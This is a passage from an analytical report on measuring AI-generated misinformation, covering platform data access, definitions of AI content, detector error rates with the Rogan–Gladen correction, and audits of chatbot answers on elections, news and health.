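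The most ambitious collaboration was a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Outside academics designed them with Meta's staff. Meta paid the costs and its employees handled the raw data, while the academics had the final say over the papers. In one experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranked feed with a chronological one for a random group of consenting users, from late September to late December 2020. Users with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources than those with the ranked feed. The two groups' political attitudes hardly differed after three months.

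Many readers concluded that Facebook's ranking software keeps misinformation down. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, the journal that had published the experiment, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that Facebook had temporarily changed the ranked feed during the experiment. After the election, it had made emergency changes to limit false claims of voter fraud, such as giving more weight to publishers that it rated as reliable. These changes reduced the misinformation that the comparison group saw.

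The experiment remains a fair test of the two feeds as they were in those months. It can't show what the ranked feed did in an ordinary month, and the emergency changes may partly explain the size of the gap. The letter also matters for any measurement of prevalence. If a company can lower $m$ within days by adjusting its software, a prevalence estimate describes a platform only under its settings when researchers collected the data, and outsiders usually don't know what those settings were.

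Michael Wagner, an academic whom the project invited as an observer, judged the research rigorous but did not recommend it as a model. He called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta's staff knew what data existed and the outside researchers didn't, which limited the questions the researchers could think to ask.

### Pressure in the United States

No American law gives researchers rights like those in Article 40, and some who do this work have faced lawsuits and investigations. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, after the group used scraped data in reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed. Even winning a case can cost a research group a lot of money, so smaller groups may decide not to publish.

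The Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the best-known centres for studying online falsehoods, lost most of its staff in 2024 after it was sued and received subpoenas from a Republican-led committee of the US House of Representatives. The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, argued that academics had helped officials pressure platforms into removing lawful speech. The observatory's researchers said they had only reported posts to the platforms, which made their own decisions. Jordan mostly objected to the reporting of posts, but the subpoenas and legal bills also affected researchers who counted them.

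Funding has shrunk too. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, began cancelling grants for work on misinformation, saying it would not support research that could be used to infringe on protected speech. Science Feedback reports that platforms cut fact-checking and support for disinformation research in the same period, which observers often attributed to American political pressure.

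The dispute has since reached Europe. The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) notes that the DSA has come under fierce attack in the US. On 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pushing American platforms to censor speech. They were Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the DSA's early enforcement, and four people who ran organisations that monitor hate speech and disinformation, including the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, who lives in the US. European researchers who ask American companies for data under Article 40 may now have to consider whether their findings could lead the US to deny them a visa.

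## Deciding whether AI made it

A researcher with every record a platform holds would still have to define "AI-generated" and then decide which false posts fit the definition. Mistakes in either step change the measured share of false posts that AI made.

### Where "AI-generated" begins

Few people would dispute that AI made a video in which an avatar reads a script. Most of the hard cases involve a person and a machine working on the same item. The table lists five invented examples of false posts and shows how three common tests would classify each.

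| False post | Fact-checker looking at the pictures | Text detector | EU marking rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI avatar reads out a script | Counts it, if the avatar looks artificial | Has nothing to read, unless someone transcribes the script | Cover it |
| A real photo of a protest, with a crowd that AI has enlarged | Counts it, if the join shows | Has nothing to read | Cover it |
| A real clip of a politician, with an AI-cloned voice | Probably misses it | Has nothing to read | Probably cover it |
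| An article that a person wrote and AI translated | Misses it | May flag it | Exempt it |
| A post that a person wrote and a chatbot polished | Misses it | May call it mixed | Exempt it, if the meaning is the same |

The last column refers to Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on their systems' output. The final guidelines exempt AI translations and standard editing that doesn't change the substance, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. Single-purpose tools such as voice cloners may be covered, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*.

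The translated article is the hardest of the five to classify. AI produced every word, so it counts as AI-generated if the test is what produced the text. But a person supplied the false claim and the whole argument. False stories often cross borders in Europe, so including AI translations could considerably raise a count of AI-generated misinformation.

The EU's drafters also struggled with this. An early version of the voluntary code that accompanies Article 50 had a taxonomy separating AI-generated from AI-assisted content, but the second draft removed it, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026).

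In everyday use, "deepfake" usually means a fake of a real person, and "Dr. Navarro" in the honey video impersonates nobody. But the draft EU guidelines also covered realistic depictions of people who don't exist, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*. By that reading she is a deepfake, and anyone who publishes such a video professionally must label it.

Counting AI-assisted writing as AI-made can nearly double the measured share of AI content. Pangram, the detection company behind the 41% figure for long LinkedIn posts, also scanned articles on X, the platform's format for long texts. Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, reports that 23.9% were fully AI-generated and another 22.9% were AI-assisted or mixed, for a combined 47%.

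Images have the same problem. Chrysidis and colleagues put edited images in a separate category from AI-generated ones. If AI had done all the editing, the AI share of their misleading images would rise from 16% to 40%. That is an extreme case, because people doctored photographs long before generative AI. But many photo-editing programs now include AI functions, and Community Note writers seldom say which tool was used.

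### What fact-checkers can see

Science Feedback's fact-checkers inspected each post they had judged to be misinformation and recorded whether it contained AI-generated elements and whether the platform or creator had clearly labelled it. They checked only images and video for AI, but the AI share is calculated out of all misinformation posts, including text-only posts.

Multiplying that share by the prevalence of misinformation, as before, gives the last column of the table.

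| Platform | Misinformation, share of topical views | AI share of that misinformation | AI-made misinformation, share of topical views |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 24% | 6.0% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 7% | 1.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

More than half of the AI-made misinformation was about health (57% on TikTok and 61% on YouTube). The AI-made posts in the sample had about 34 million views in total, 69% of them on TikTok and 23% on YouTube.

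The ranking partly reflects what fact-checkers could examine. Posts on TikTok and YouTube are videos, while many posts on X are only text. If half of the misinformation posts on X were only text, the AI share of the rest would be 8.8%, twice the published figure.

People checking videos by eye probably miss good fakes more often than bad ones. As generators improve, fact-checkers could find fewer AI videos even while the actual number grows. They can also mistake real videos for AI, because heavy compression or a beauty filter can make a real person look synthetic. Measuring either error requires videos whose origin is known, and posts in a feed don't come with that information.

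### Notes, labels and hidden marks

User notes also depend on people inspecting posts, but more people take part and there is less control over how they decide. In the CONVEX data, searching the notes for mentions of AI missed about 40% of the notes on AI-generated images. The search makes fewer errors on other posts, since only 2% to 3% of the notes on miscaptioned or edited media mention AI.

Chrysidis and colleagues found that about 9% of the notes on AI-generated images named a specific AI model or tool. The one named most often was Grok, the chatbot built into X, and many notes linked to one of its replies. When they tested a version of Grok on images from X, it recognised about half of the AI-generated ones and wrongly flagged a fifth of the real ones. Grok's verdict is therefore weak evidence that an image is AI-generated, though users who rate the note may still find it persuasive.

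Only 16.5% of the AI-made posts in Science Feedback's sample carried a label from the platform or the creator, although labels look like a simpler way to identify such posts. The study also gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube, and describes them as the rate on each platform, but they can't be. If one labelled post made up 0.9% of the AI-made misinformation from YouTube, the YouTube sample must have contained at least 105 AI-made misinformation posts. AI-made posts were 19% of the misinformation there, so the sample would have needed about 550 misinformation posts. The team drew at most 2,400 posts for any platform, and at YouTube's prevalence of 12.3%, that many would include fewer than 300 misinformation posts.

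The figures do make sense as shares of all the AI-made misinformation in the study. They add up to about 16.5%, and 15 labelled posts on TikTok, 2 on Facebook and 1 on YouTube, out of 109 in total, would produce all of them. If each platform contributed a similar number of relevant posts, about 60 to 65 of the 109 came from TikTok, 25 from YouTube and 11 from Facebook. The labelling rate would then be roughly one in four on TikTok, one in 25 on YouTube and two in 11 on Facebook. Only the TikTok rate is based on enough posts to be informative.

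A higher rate on TikTok fits the platforms' rules. TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI content and shows the label on the video itself. YouTube puts its notice in the description, and Meta's "AI Info" label is in a menu that most people never open. X and LinkedIn don't explicitly require labels on AI content.

Counting only labelled posts would have put the AI share of TikTok's misinformation at about 6% instead of 24%. Labels are probably even less reliable for misinformation than for AI content in general, because people who want to deceive viewers have little reason to admit using AI.

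Platforms can also apply labels automatically if a file contains data about its origin. Some AI tools record this in the file's metadata, and some add a watermark, a pattern in the pixels, sound or wording that software can find but people don't notice. A screenshot usually doesn't keep the original file's metadata. Watermarks tend to survive copying better, but heavy editing can damage them, and software that finds one company's watermark generally can't find another's.

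The EU's final code asks companies to use at least two layers of marking where necessary, because no single technique is good enough, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). It also expects them to offer detection tools that researchers can use. This could eventually make AI-generated content much easier to count, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. People can also run some models on their own computers and leave the marks out.

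A mark is therefore strong evidence that somebody used AI, but its absence is very weak evidence that nobody did. A mark also doesn't show how much the AI did. In 2024 Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" after photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs they had only retouched.

### Image detectors and newer generators

Automatic detectors are the only practical way to check millions of posts. Researchers describe their accuracy by *sensitivity*, the share of AI-made items that a detector flags, and *specificity*, the share of other items that it does not flag.

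Chrysidis and colleagues measured both for six detectors, using images that people had posted on X. They took the 10,866 AI-generated images in their data from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of real images with misleading captions, matched by year. Three of the detectors were specialised tools for spotting synthetic images. The other three were general AI models that can read images, and the researchers asked them whether each image was real.

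| Detector | Type | AI images caught | Real images wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | Specialised | 41% | 25% | 58% |
| RINE | Specialised | 53% | 31% | 61% |
| B-Free | Specialised | 53% | 28% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 27B | General | 70% | 31% | 70% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | General | 52% | 21% | 66% |
| GPT-5-mini | General | 55% | 15% | 70% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so none of these results is impressive. Gemma's score may also be inflated, because a Gemma 3 model helped label the images.

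All six detectors became less sensitive over time. RINE caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025, when its overall accuracy was 54%. Gemma's detection rate fell from 82% to 62%, and Grok's from 61% to 46%. This is probably because the detectors had learned to recognise the flaws of older image generators, which are less common in images from newer ones. The rate of false alarms stayed fairly stable.

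About 9% of the test's AI-image labels are probably wrong, so detectors sometimes lost points for correct answers. The images came only from posts that somebody had flagged, so the test left out fakes so convincing that nobody questioned them, and detectors might do even worse on those. Newer models than these six may do better, though they will also have to detect images from newer generators.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

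A detector with known error rates can still give a good estimate of the AI share, even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Let $p$ be the true AI share, $q$ the share that the detector flags, $Se$ its sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. The flagged items are the AI items that it catches plus the other items that it wrongly accuses:

$$q = p \times Se + (1 - p)(1 - Sp)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

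$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Suppose a detector flags 3% of posts, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The true share of AI-made posts is then (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%. In a sample of 10,000 posts, about 128 would be AI-made, and the detector would catch about 103 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 197 of the other 9,872, so about two thirds of the flagged posts would be false alarms. If the specificity were 97% instead, false alarms alone could account for the 3% of posts flagged, and the estimate would fall to zero.

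Small errors in specificity matter much less when the detector flags a large share of posts:

| Specificity | True share if 3% of posts are flagged | True share if 25% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0% | 28.6% |
| 98% | 1.3% | 29.5% |
| 99% | 2.5% | 30.4% |
| 99.9% | 3.6% | 31.2% |

(All rows assume a sensitivity of 80%.) Rare content is therefore much harder to measure than common content, and AI-generated misinformation makes up a small share of everything on a platform.

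The formula works for human judgement too. If Science Feedback's fact-checkers caught 60% of the AI videos on TikTok and wrongly labelled 2% of the others as AI, the true AI share would be (0.24 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or 38%. AI-made misinformation would then make up about 9.5% of TikTok views on the five topics, instead of 6%. Both error rates are guesses, because nobody has measured how well these fact-checkers spot AI.

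The correction becomes unreliable when a detector is barely better than chance, because the formula divides by $Se + Sp - 1$. For RINE in late 2025, that was only about 0.08, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would become an error of about 12 points in the estimate.

The error rates also have to come from the same kind of material as the posts researchers want to count, and from the same period. Suppose a detector's specificity stays at 70%, but its sensitivity falls from 75% to 39%, much as RINE's did. If AI made 20% of the images in late 2025, the detector would flag 31.8% of all the images. A researcher who corrected that figure with the old sensitivity would estimate that AI made only 4%. Corrected estimates could therefore fall towards zero while AI images were spreading quickly.

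### Estimating the share for a whole body of text

It's possible to estimate how much of a body of text AI wrote without deciding who wrote any particular item. The method uses differences in how often people and AI models use certain words. Suppose that "delve" appears in 0.1% of posts that people write and in 5% of posts that chatbots write. If it appears in 0.5% of a new collection, and $\alpha$ is the share that chatbots wrote, then

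$$0.1\% \times (1 - \alpha) + 5\% \times \alpha = 0.5\%$$

and $\alpha$ is about 8%. This is the same correction as before, with a single word as the detector. The word catches only one AI-written post in 20, so it's useless for judging a post, but it can still give a reasonable estimate for a million of them.

In practice, researchers combine many words. They estimate how likely each text $x_i$ would be if a person had written it, $P(x_i)$, and if a chatbot had, $Q(x_i)$. They then choose the $\alpha$ that makes the whole collection most likely, by maximising

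$$\sum_i \log\left[(1 - \alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\right]$$

In 2024, a team led from Stanford University used this method on peer reviews written for AI conferences and estimated that chatbots had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text.

The method needs a sample of human writing of the same kind, ideally from before ChatGPT, and a sample of AI writing that resembles what people actually get from chatbots. Both samples go out of date, because people pick up words from chatbots, which makes human writing look more like AI writing, and new models don't write the way old ones did. Social media posts are also harder to analyse than peer reviews because they are shorter and cover more subjects.

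To estimate the AI share of written misinformation, researchers would need to run the method on a large collection of posts that fact-checkers had already judged false. A study like Science Feedback's produces a few hundred posts per platform, which would be too few. A word that appears in 0.5% of posts would turn up in only one or two posts out of 300.

### Counts of all AI content

Several large studies have counted AI content on social media, true or false. Their figures are much larger than most estimates of AI-generated misinformation.

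| Count | What the counters scanned | Flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, images | About 2.2 million images in posts on X about the US election, July–September 2024 | 12.33% |
| Chen and colleagues, text | 24.7 million posts from the same collection | 1.37% |
| Pangram | About 1 million posts of more than 50 words on five platforms, from April 2026 | 13.8% |
| GPTZero | Posts on LinkedIn, Facebook, X, YouTube and Reddit, July–October 2026 | 18% |

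The election figures come from *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each image was AI-generated. For the text, they trained a smaller language model on human-written tweets from the 2020 election and on imitations written by four AI models. In testing, both detectors scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of AI-generated items a detector catches with the share of its flagged items that are AI-generated.

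The percentages in the table are the shares the detectors flagged, uncorrected for errors. If the text detector had a sensitivity and specificity of 96%, which would fit its test score, it would have flagged about 4% of the posts even if people had written them all. It flagged only 1.37%, so its specificity on real posts must have been at least 98.6%. Assuming a sensitivity of 90%, the true share would be 0.4% at a specificity of 99% and 1.4% at a specificity of 99.9%. The test score isn't precise enough to show which of these specificities is right.

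The 12% figure for images has the same weakness. If GPT-4o classified 96% of both AI-generated and real images correctly, the true share would be about 9%. But the real images in its test came from a general collection of web pictures, and images in political posts may be harder to judge. In the CONVEX test of six detectors, even the one with the fewest false alarms flagged 15% of real images. With that false alarm rate, GPT-4o would have flagged more than 12% of the images in election posts even if none were AI-generated. The images it flagged probably include many that were AI-generated, since people were sharing plenty of them in 2024, but the true share could be well below or above 12%.

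Pangram and GPTZero both sell AI detectors, so they benefit when people believe that AI writing is everywhere. Their data also come from their own users, through browser extensions. GPTZero's extension scans posts only for users who are logged in and have switched on automatic scanning, according to its help pages.

Accuracy is probably the smaller problem for Pangram. The company estimates that it wrongly flags about one human-written text in 10,000, according to *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, published by 404 Media, where Pangram used to advertise. If that holds for social media posts, false alarms account for almost none of the 13.8%. Such company claims are hard to verify because they rely on private data and methods, so *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) independently audited Pangram, GPTZero, a third commercial tool and a free one,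 measuring how often each flagged human writing as AI and how often it missed AI text.

The choice of users matters more. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told 404 Media that 13.8% is probably a lower bound, because people who install an AI detector probably avoid AI content more than others do. That is plausible, but people might also install one because their feeds are full of AI writing. LinkedIn made up a third of the scanned items and 62% of those that Pangram flagged. Without LinkedIn, the average would fall from 13.8% to about 8%. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how much time Pangram's users spend on LinkedIn, and people who care about AI writing at work may spend more time there than most.

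Both companies count each post once, however many of their users saw it, so their figures don't measure exposure. Pangram also leaves out posts of 50 words or fewer, which AI is less likely to have written. Spero reports an AI share of almost 26% for items longer than 250 words.

*Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports the share of content that GPTZero classified as AI-generated on each platform, which was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube. Pangram's figures are roughly similar for Reddit (4.4%) and X (10%, excluding replies). The LinkedIn figures, 42% from GPTZero and 41% from Pangram, aren't directly comparable, because GPTZero's covers posts of all the lengths it scanned and Pangram's covers only the longest posts. Pangram's published shares imply a figure of about 26% for everything on LinkedIn over 50 words, including comments.

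GPTZero's combined figure for social media also rose, from about 10% of posts in February 2026 to 19% in October, Hutchinson (2026) reports in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*. But the first figure covers LinkedIn, X and Reddit, and the second also includes Facebook and YouTube. The average could have doubled because the mix of platforms changed, even if the AI share on each platform had been at its October level all along. In that case, if users' scans had been 10% LinkedIn, 30% X and 60% Reddit in February, the average would have been 11%. If they had been 25% LinkedIn, 20% Facebook, 25% X, 15% Reddit and 15% YouTube in October, it would have been 20%. AI writing on social media probably did increase during the year, but the trend for each platform would be much better evidence than the combined average.

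## False answers from chatbots and AI search

In tests before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the chatbot Claude gave voter registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR report. A voter who trusted those dates could have missed the chance to register. This false answer fits the definition of AI-generated misinformation because a generative AI system wrote it.

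Samples of social media posts don't capture the false answers that chatbots give. A chatbot writes each answer on request for one person, and usually nobody else sees it. The answer has no public view count, keyword searches can't find it, and other users can't attach a correction to it. The same is true of the AI summaries that search engines now place above their links. The main exception is Grok, which also replies to users in public threads on X.

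### Questions, errors and trust

Measuring this part of the footprint takes three numbers:

$$\text{false answers relied on} = \text{questions asked} \times \text{error rate on those questions} \times \text{share of users who rely on the answer}$$

The first two terms give the number of false answers people see, and the third narrows this to those they believe or act on.

The Michigan error came from a study that the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 5.9% of the answers in that study contained errors that could mislead a voter. If 10 million Americans each asked a chatbot one question about how to vote, 590,000 would see a misleading answer at that rate. If a third of them didn't check it elsewhere, about 197,000 would rely on it. The 10 million and the one-third are assumptions.

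AI companies know the first term and publish little about it. Outsiders have estimated the second many times, but mostly with questions they picked themselves. Almost nothing is known about the third. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, cites a survey in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports an American survey by a political consultants' foundation in which only 1% named AI as their most credible source of election information. The two findings are compatible, since a person can trust a summary and still rank a newspaper above it. Neither survey shows what people do after they read an answer.

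### How many people ask

About half of US adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to a June 2026 Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Only about 10% of Americans say they get news from chatbots, while 60% say they read AI summaries of search results, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies disinformation. In the consultants' survey, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election details from an AI search summary. The best figures from outside the US are older. A 2025 Reuters Institute survey of 48 countries found that 7% of people, and 15% of those under 25, used AI assistants for news each week.

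The denominator is unclear here too. States United reports that about four in ten *adults* use chatbots to search for information, but a caption in the original NPR story, McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, gives the figure as 42% of chatbot *users*, which would be about two in ten adults.

All these surveys count people instead of questions, so a daily user who asks fifty questions about the news counts the same as one who asks only for recipes. The 60% figure also leaves out anyone who didn't notice that AI wrote the summary.

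### Questions chosen to be hard

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sites, regularly asks chatbots about falsehoods already in circulation. In August 2025, the ten chatbots it tested repeated the false claim in 35% of their responses, up from 18% a year earlier, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). Much of that rise came from chatbots answering more often. They declined to answer 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%. The average also gives every chatbot equal weight, regardless of how many people use it. The Decoder lists rates from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot, which has far fewer users than ChatGPT (40%).

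NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes NewsGuard's newest test, a July 2026 collaboration with NPR. It used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots, which debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures, and the claims and chatbots differ from those of 2025, so the drop from 35% in 2025 to about 25% is only weak evidence of improvement.

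AI search summaries did worse. Microsoft Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the queries, but most of those that appeared failed to debunk the stories. Google objected that such queries are "rare", which is a fair point against using the results to measure prevalence. Bing stopped generating summaries for the failed queries after NPR sent them to Microsoft. Companies can fix their answers to the exact questions that auditors publish without fixing their answers to similar ones, so repeating an old test may exaggerate progress.

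Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and counted 39 major errors in the first five months, some of which the chatbots later corrected. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of answers. The chatbots gave false answers both before and after the charity published its own fact-checks, so publishing a correction evidently doesn't always prevent the error. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more errors where dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, as is usually the case in the first hours of a false story.

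### Questions people really ask

For the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions taken from audiences' real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 journalists assessed them. Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem.

The 45% includes problems other than false claims. The most common was sourcing (31%), such as a link that didn't support the claim beside it. The closest figure to a misinformation rate is the share of answers with significant inaccuracies, meaning ones that could materially mislead a reader. Adding up the published counts for the four assistants gives 464 such answers, or 17%. Including answers with seriously wrong quotations raises the share to 20%. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers,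 by far the most of any assistant, but it had the lowest share of significant inaccuracies, at 14%, compared with 20% for ChatGPT.

The assistants tested are now several generations old. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in its first test, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one.

De la Fuente and colleagues tested six newer models in June 2026. For each of ten US states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions, after consulting election officials, and five leading questions that contained false or misleading claims. They asked every question in English and Spanish, collecting 2,400 answers in total. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports an audit in which a company called Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to four chatbots. *Half of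 answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026), from the medical publisher BMJ Group, reports another, in which researchers asked five chatbots about health.

| Audit | Questions | What counted as failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | News, from audiences' searches | Significant inaccuracy | 17% (calculated) |
| Bot Mutiny, on the Dewey Square study | How to vote, October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
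| de la Fuente and colleagues, in English | How to vote, June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, in English | The same | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| BMJ Group | Health | "Somewhat" or "highly" problematic | Half |

The measured rate of false answers depends heavily on whether omissions count. CyberScoop describes a study in which ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. Every name on such a list may be correct, but the reader may conclude that nobody else is running.

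Most of these averages also give every chatbot equal weight, though people use some more than others. In the ISD test, GPT-5.5 gave an incomplete, outdated or wrong answer to 11% of the English voter questions and Gemini to 16%, while the other four models did so for 34% to 39%. The 29% in the table is the unweighted average of the six models. If we assume that 70% of voters' questions went to ChatGPT, 15% to Gemini and the rest evenly to the others, then weighting the models by use, as one would weight posts by views, gives a rate of about 16%.

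The questions also need to be weighted by how many people ask them, because the average counts each one equally. Leaving sourcing aside, the EBU's journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war and in 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

Test conditions differ from ordinary use in ways that can make chatbots' answers better or worse. The broadcasters lifted the technical blocks that normally keep AI companies from their articles, which probably made the answers better than those ordinary users got. ISD picked states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which probably made the answers worse. It also reached five of its six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the safeguards of the consumer apps. Meta made the same complaint when Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*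 tested models that way in 2024, calling the analysis "meaningless". Real users also ask follow-up questions, and chatbots may draw on users' earlier conversations.

In the ISD test, leading questions seem to have produced fewer errors than ordinary ones. No model affirmed the false claim in more than 4% of the leading questions in English, which is at most two answers out of 50. The web has many rebuttals of old stories about rigged voting machines, but few pages cover county deadlines, which change. A lack of good sources probably matters more than how leading the question is, which would also explain why chatbots failed more often on recent propaganda in NewsGuard's tests.

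Errors on ordinary questions may make up most of chatbots' false answers. Suppose people ask chatbots 1,000 news questions, 20 of them about a false story in circulation. If chatbots get a quarter of those 20 wrong and 12% of the other 980, they give five false answers about the story and roughly 118 on other topics. Most of the 118 would be mundane mistakes, such as a wrong date or an outdated figure, and much less harmful on average than successful propaganda.

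### Answers that correct people

Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, tested six chatbots while posing as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories. Using material from the profiles and feeds of real election deniers, they gave the chatbots false claims about rigged machines, mass voter fraud and voting by noncitizens. According to Ahmed (2026), *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, all six declined to endorse the claims, even under repeated pressure. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, had feared that the chatbots would flatter users by agreeing with them. He told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that they often praised the user's patriotism and then presented the evidence against the theory.

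The same responses also contained many smaller mistakes. A third contained a factual error, and half contained either an inaccuracy or a bad citation. In one, Claude correctly explained why a single bribed election worker couldn't rig an election, but added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present, which no state requires. An audit that counts any answer with a factual error as a failure would include this one, although a user who believed all of it would be better informed about election fraud.

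The chatbots were much worse with pictures. Most wrongly classified AI-generated images as authentic, even images they had generated themselves. Someone who uses a chatbot to check a suspicious photograph may therefore become more convinced that a fake is real.

There is some evidence that AI corrections change beliefs. In an experiment reported in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) found that AI-written articles and chatbot conversations both reduced belief in election rumours, immediately and at a follow-up. The articles did about as well as the conversations.

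So the number of false answers, even if somebody measured it perfectly, wouldn't show whether chatbots leave people more or less misinformed. That depends on what the same people would have read otherwise:

$$\text{net false answers} = \text{questions asked} \times (\text{error rate of AI} - \text{error rate of the alternative})$$

AI reduces people's exposure to false answers if it is more accurate than the sources it replaces. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have advised voters to use an internet search instead of AI, but that AI tools are becoming more accurate.

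NPR's test is one of the few to compare AI answers with ordinary search results. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. By that standard, chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, and AI summaries failed more often. The summaries also have a larger audience. For illustration, suppose that the failure rate on such questions is 10% for chatbots, 15% for search links and 20% for summaries. Suppose also that people put 100 questions to chatbots and 600 to search engines that show summaries, roughly the ratio of the 10% and 60% in the surveys. Compared with search links alone, the chatbots would produce five fewer failures and the summaries 30 more, so AI would add 25 failures overall. With equal numbers of questions, the two effects would cancel out.

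This calculation assumes that everyone would have searched anyway. Some people ask a chatbot about things they would never have looked up, and without it they would have kept their existing beliefs.

### What conversation logs have shown

Records of real conversations would supply the first term of the formula and, if somebody checked the answers, the second. Companies have published some analyses of their own logs. In 2025, OpenAI and a group of economists used software to sort a large sample of ChatGPT messages by purpose, without any person reading them. By that summer users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, and roughly a quarter of messages were requests for information. The researchers didn't assess whether the answers were true. Anthropic reported that elections accounted for less than 1% of Claude's use for most of 2024 and just over 1% in the days before the US vote,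 though a small share of a very large number can still be millions of questions.

Academics have also built public collections of chatbot conversations. For WildChat, researchers offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations, and gathered about a million. Anyone can fact-check the answers, but the volunteers don't represent ordinary users, and the models are long out of date.

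A newer project at MIT is studying how chatbots' answers about elections vary from user to user. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that the project's leaders say it is too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. If answers do vary a lot, audits that ask each question once from a blank account can't replace logs of users' actual conversations.

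Even if EU law gives researchers a way to obtain chatbot logs, the logs are harder to share than social media feeds because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A company could avoid most of this privacy problem by drawing a random sample of conversations about elections or health, removing personal details, and letting outside fact-checkers rate the answers.

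## What AI adds that would not have circulated anyway

A chatbot's false answer does little extra damage if the user would otherwise have met the same falsehood in a search. The extra damage from fakes on social media also depends on what people would have seen without AI, which nobody can observe.

### What an AI fake replaces

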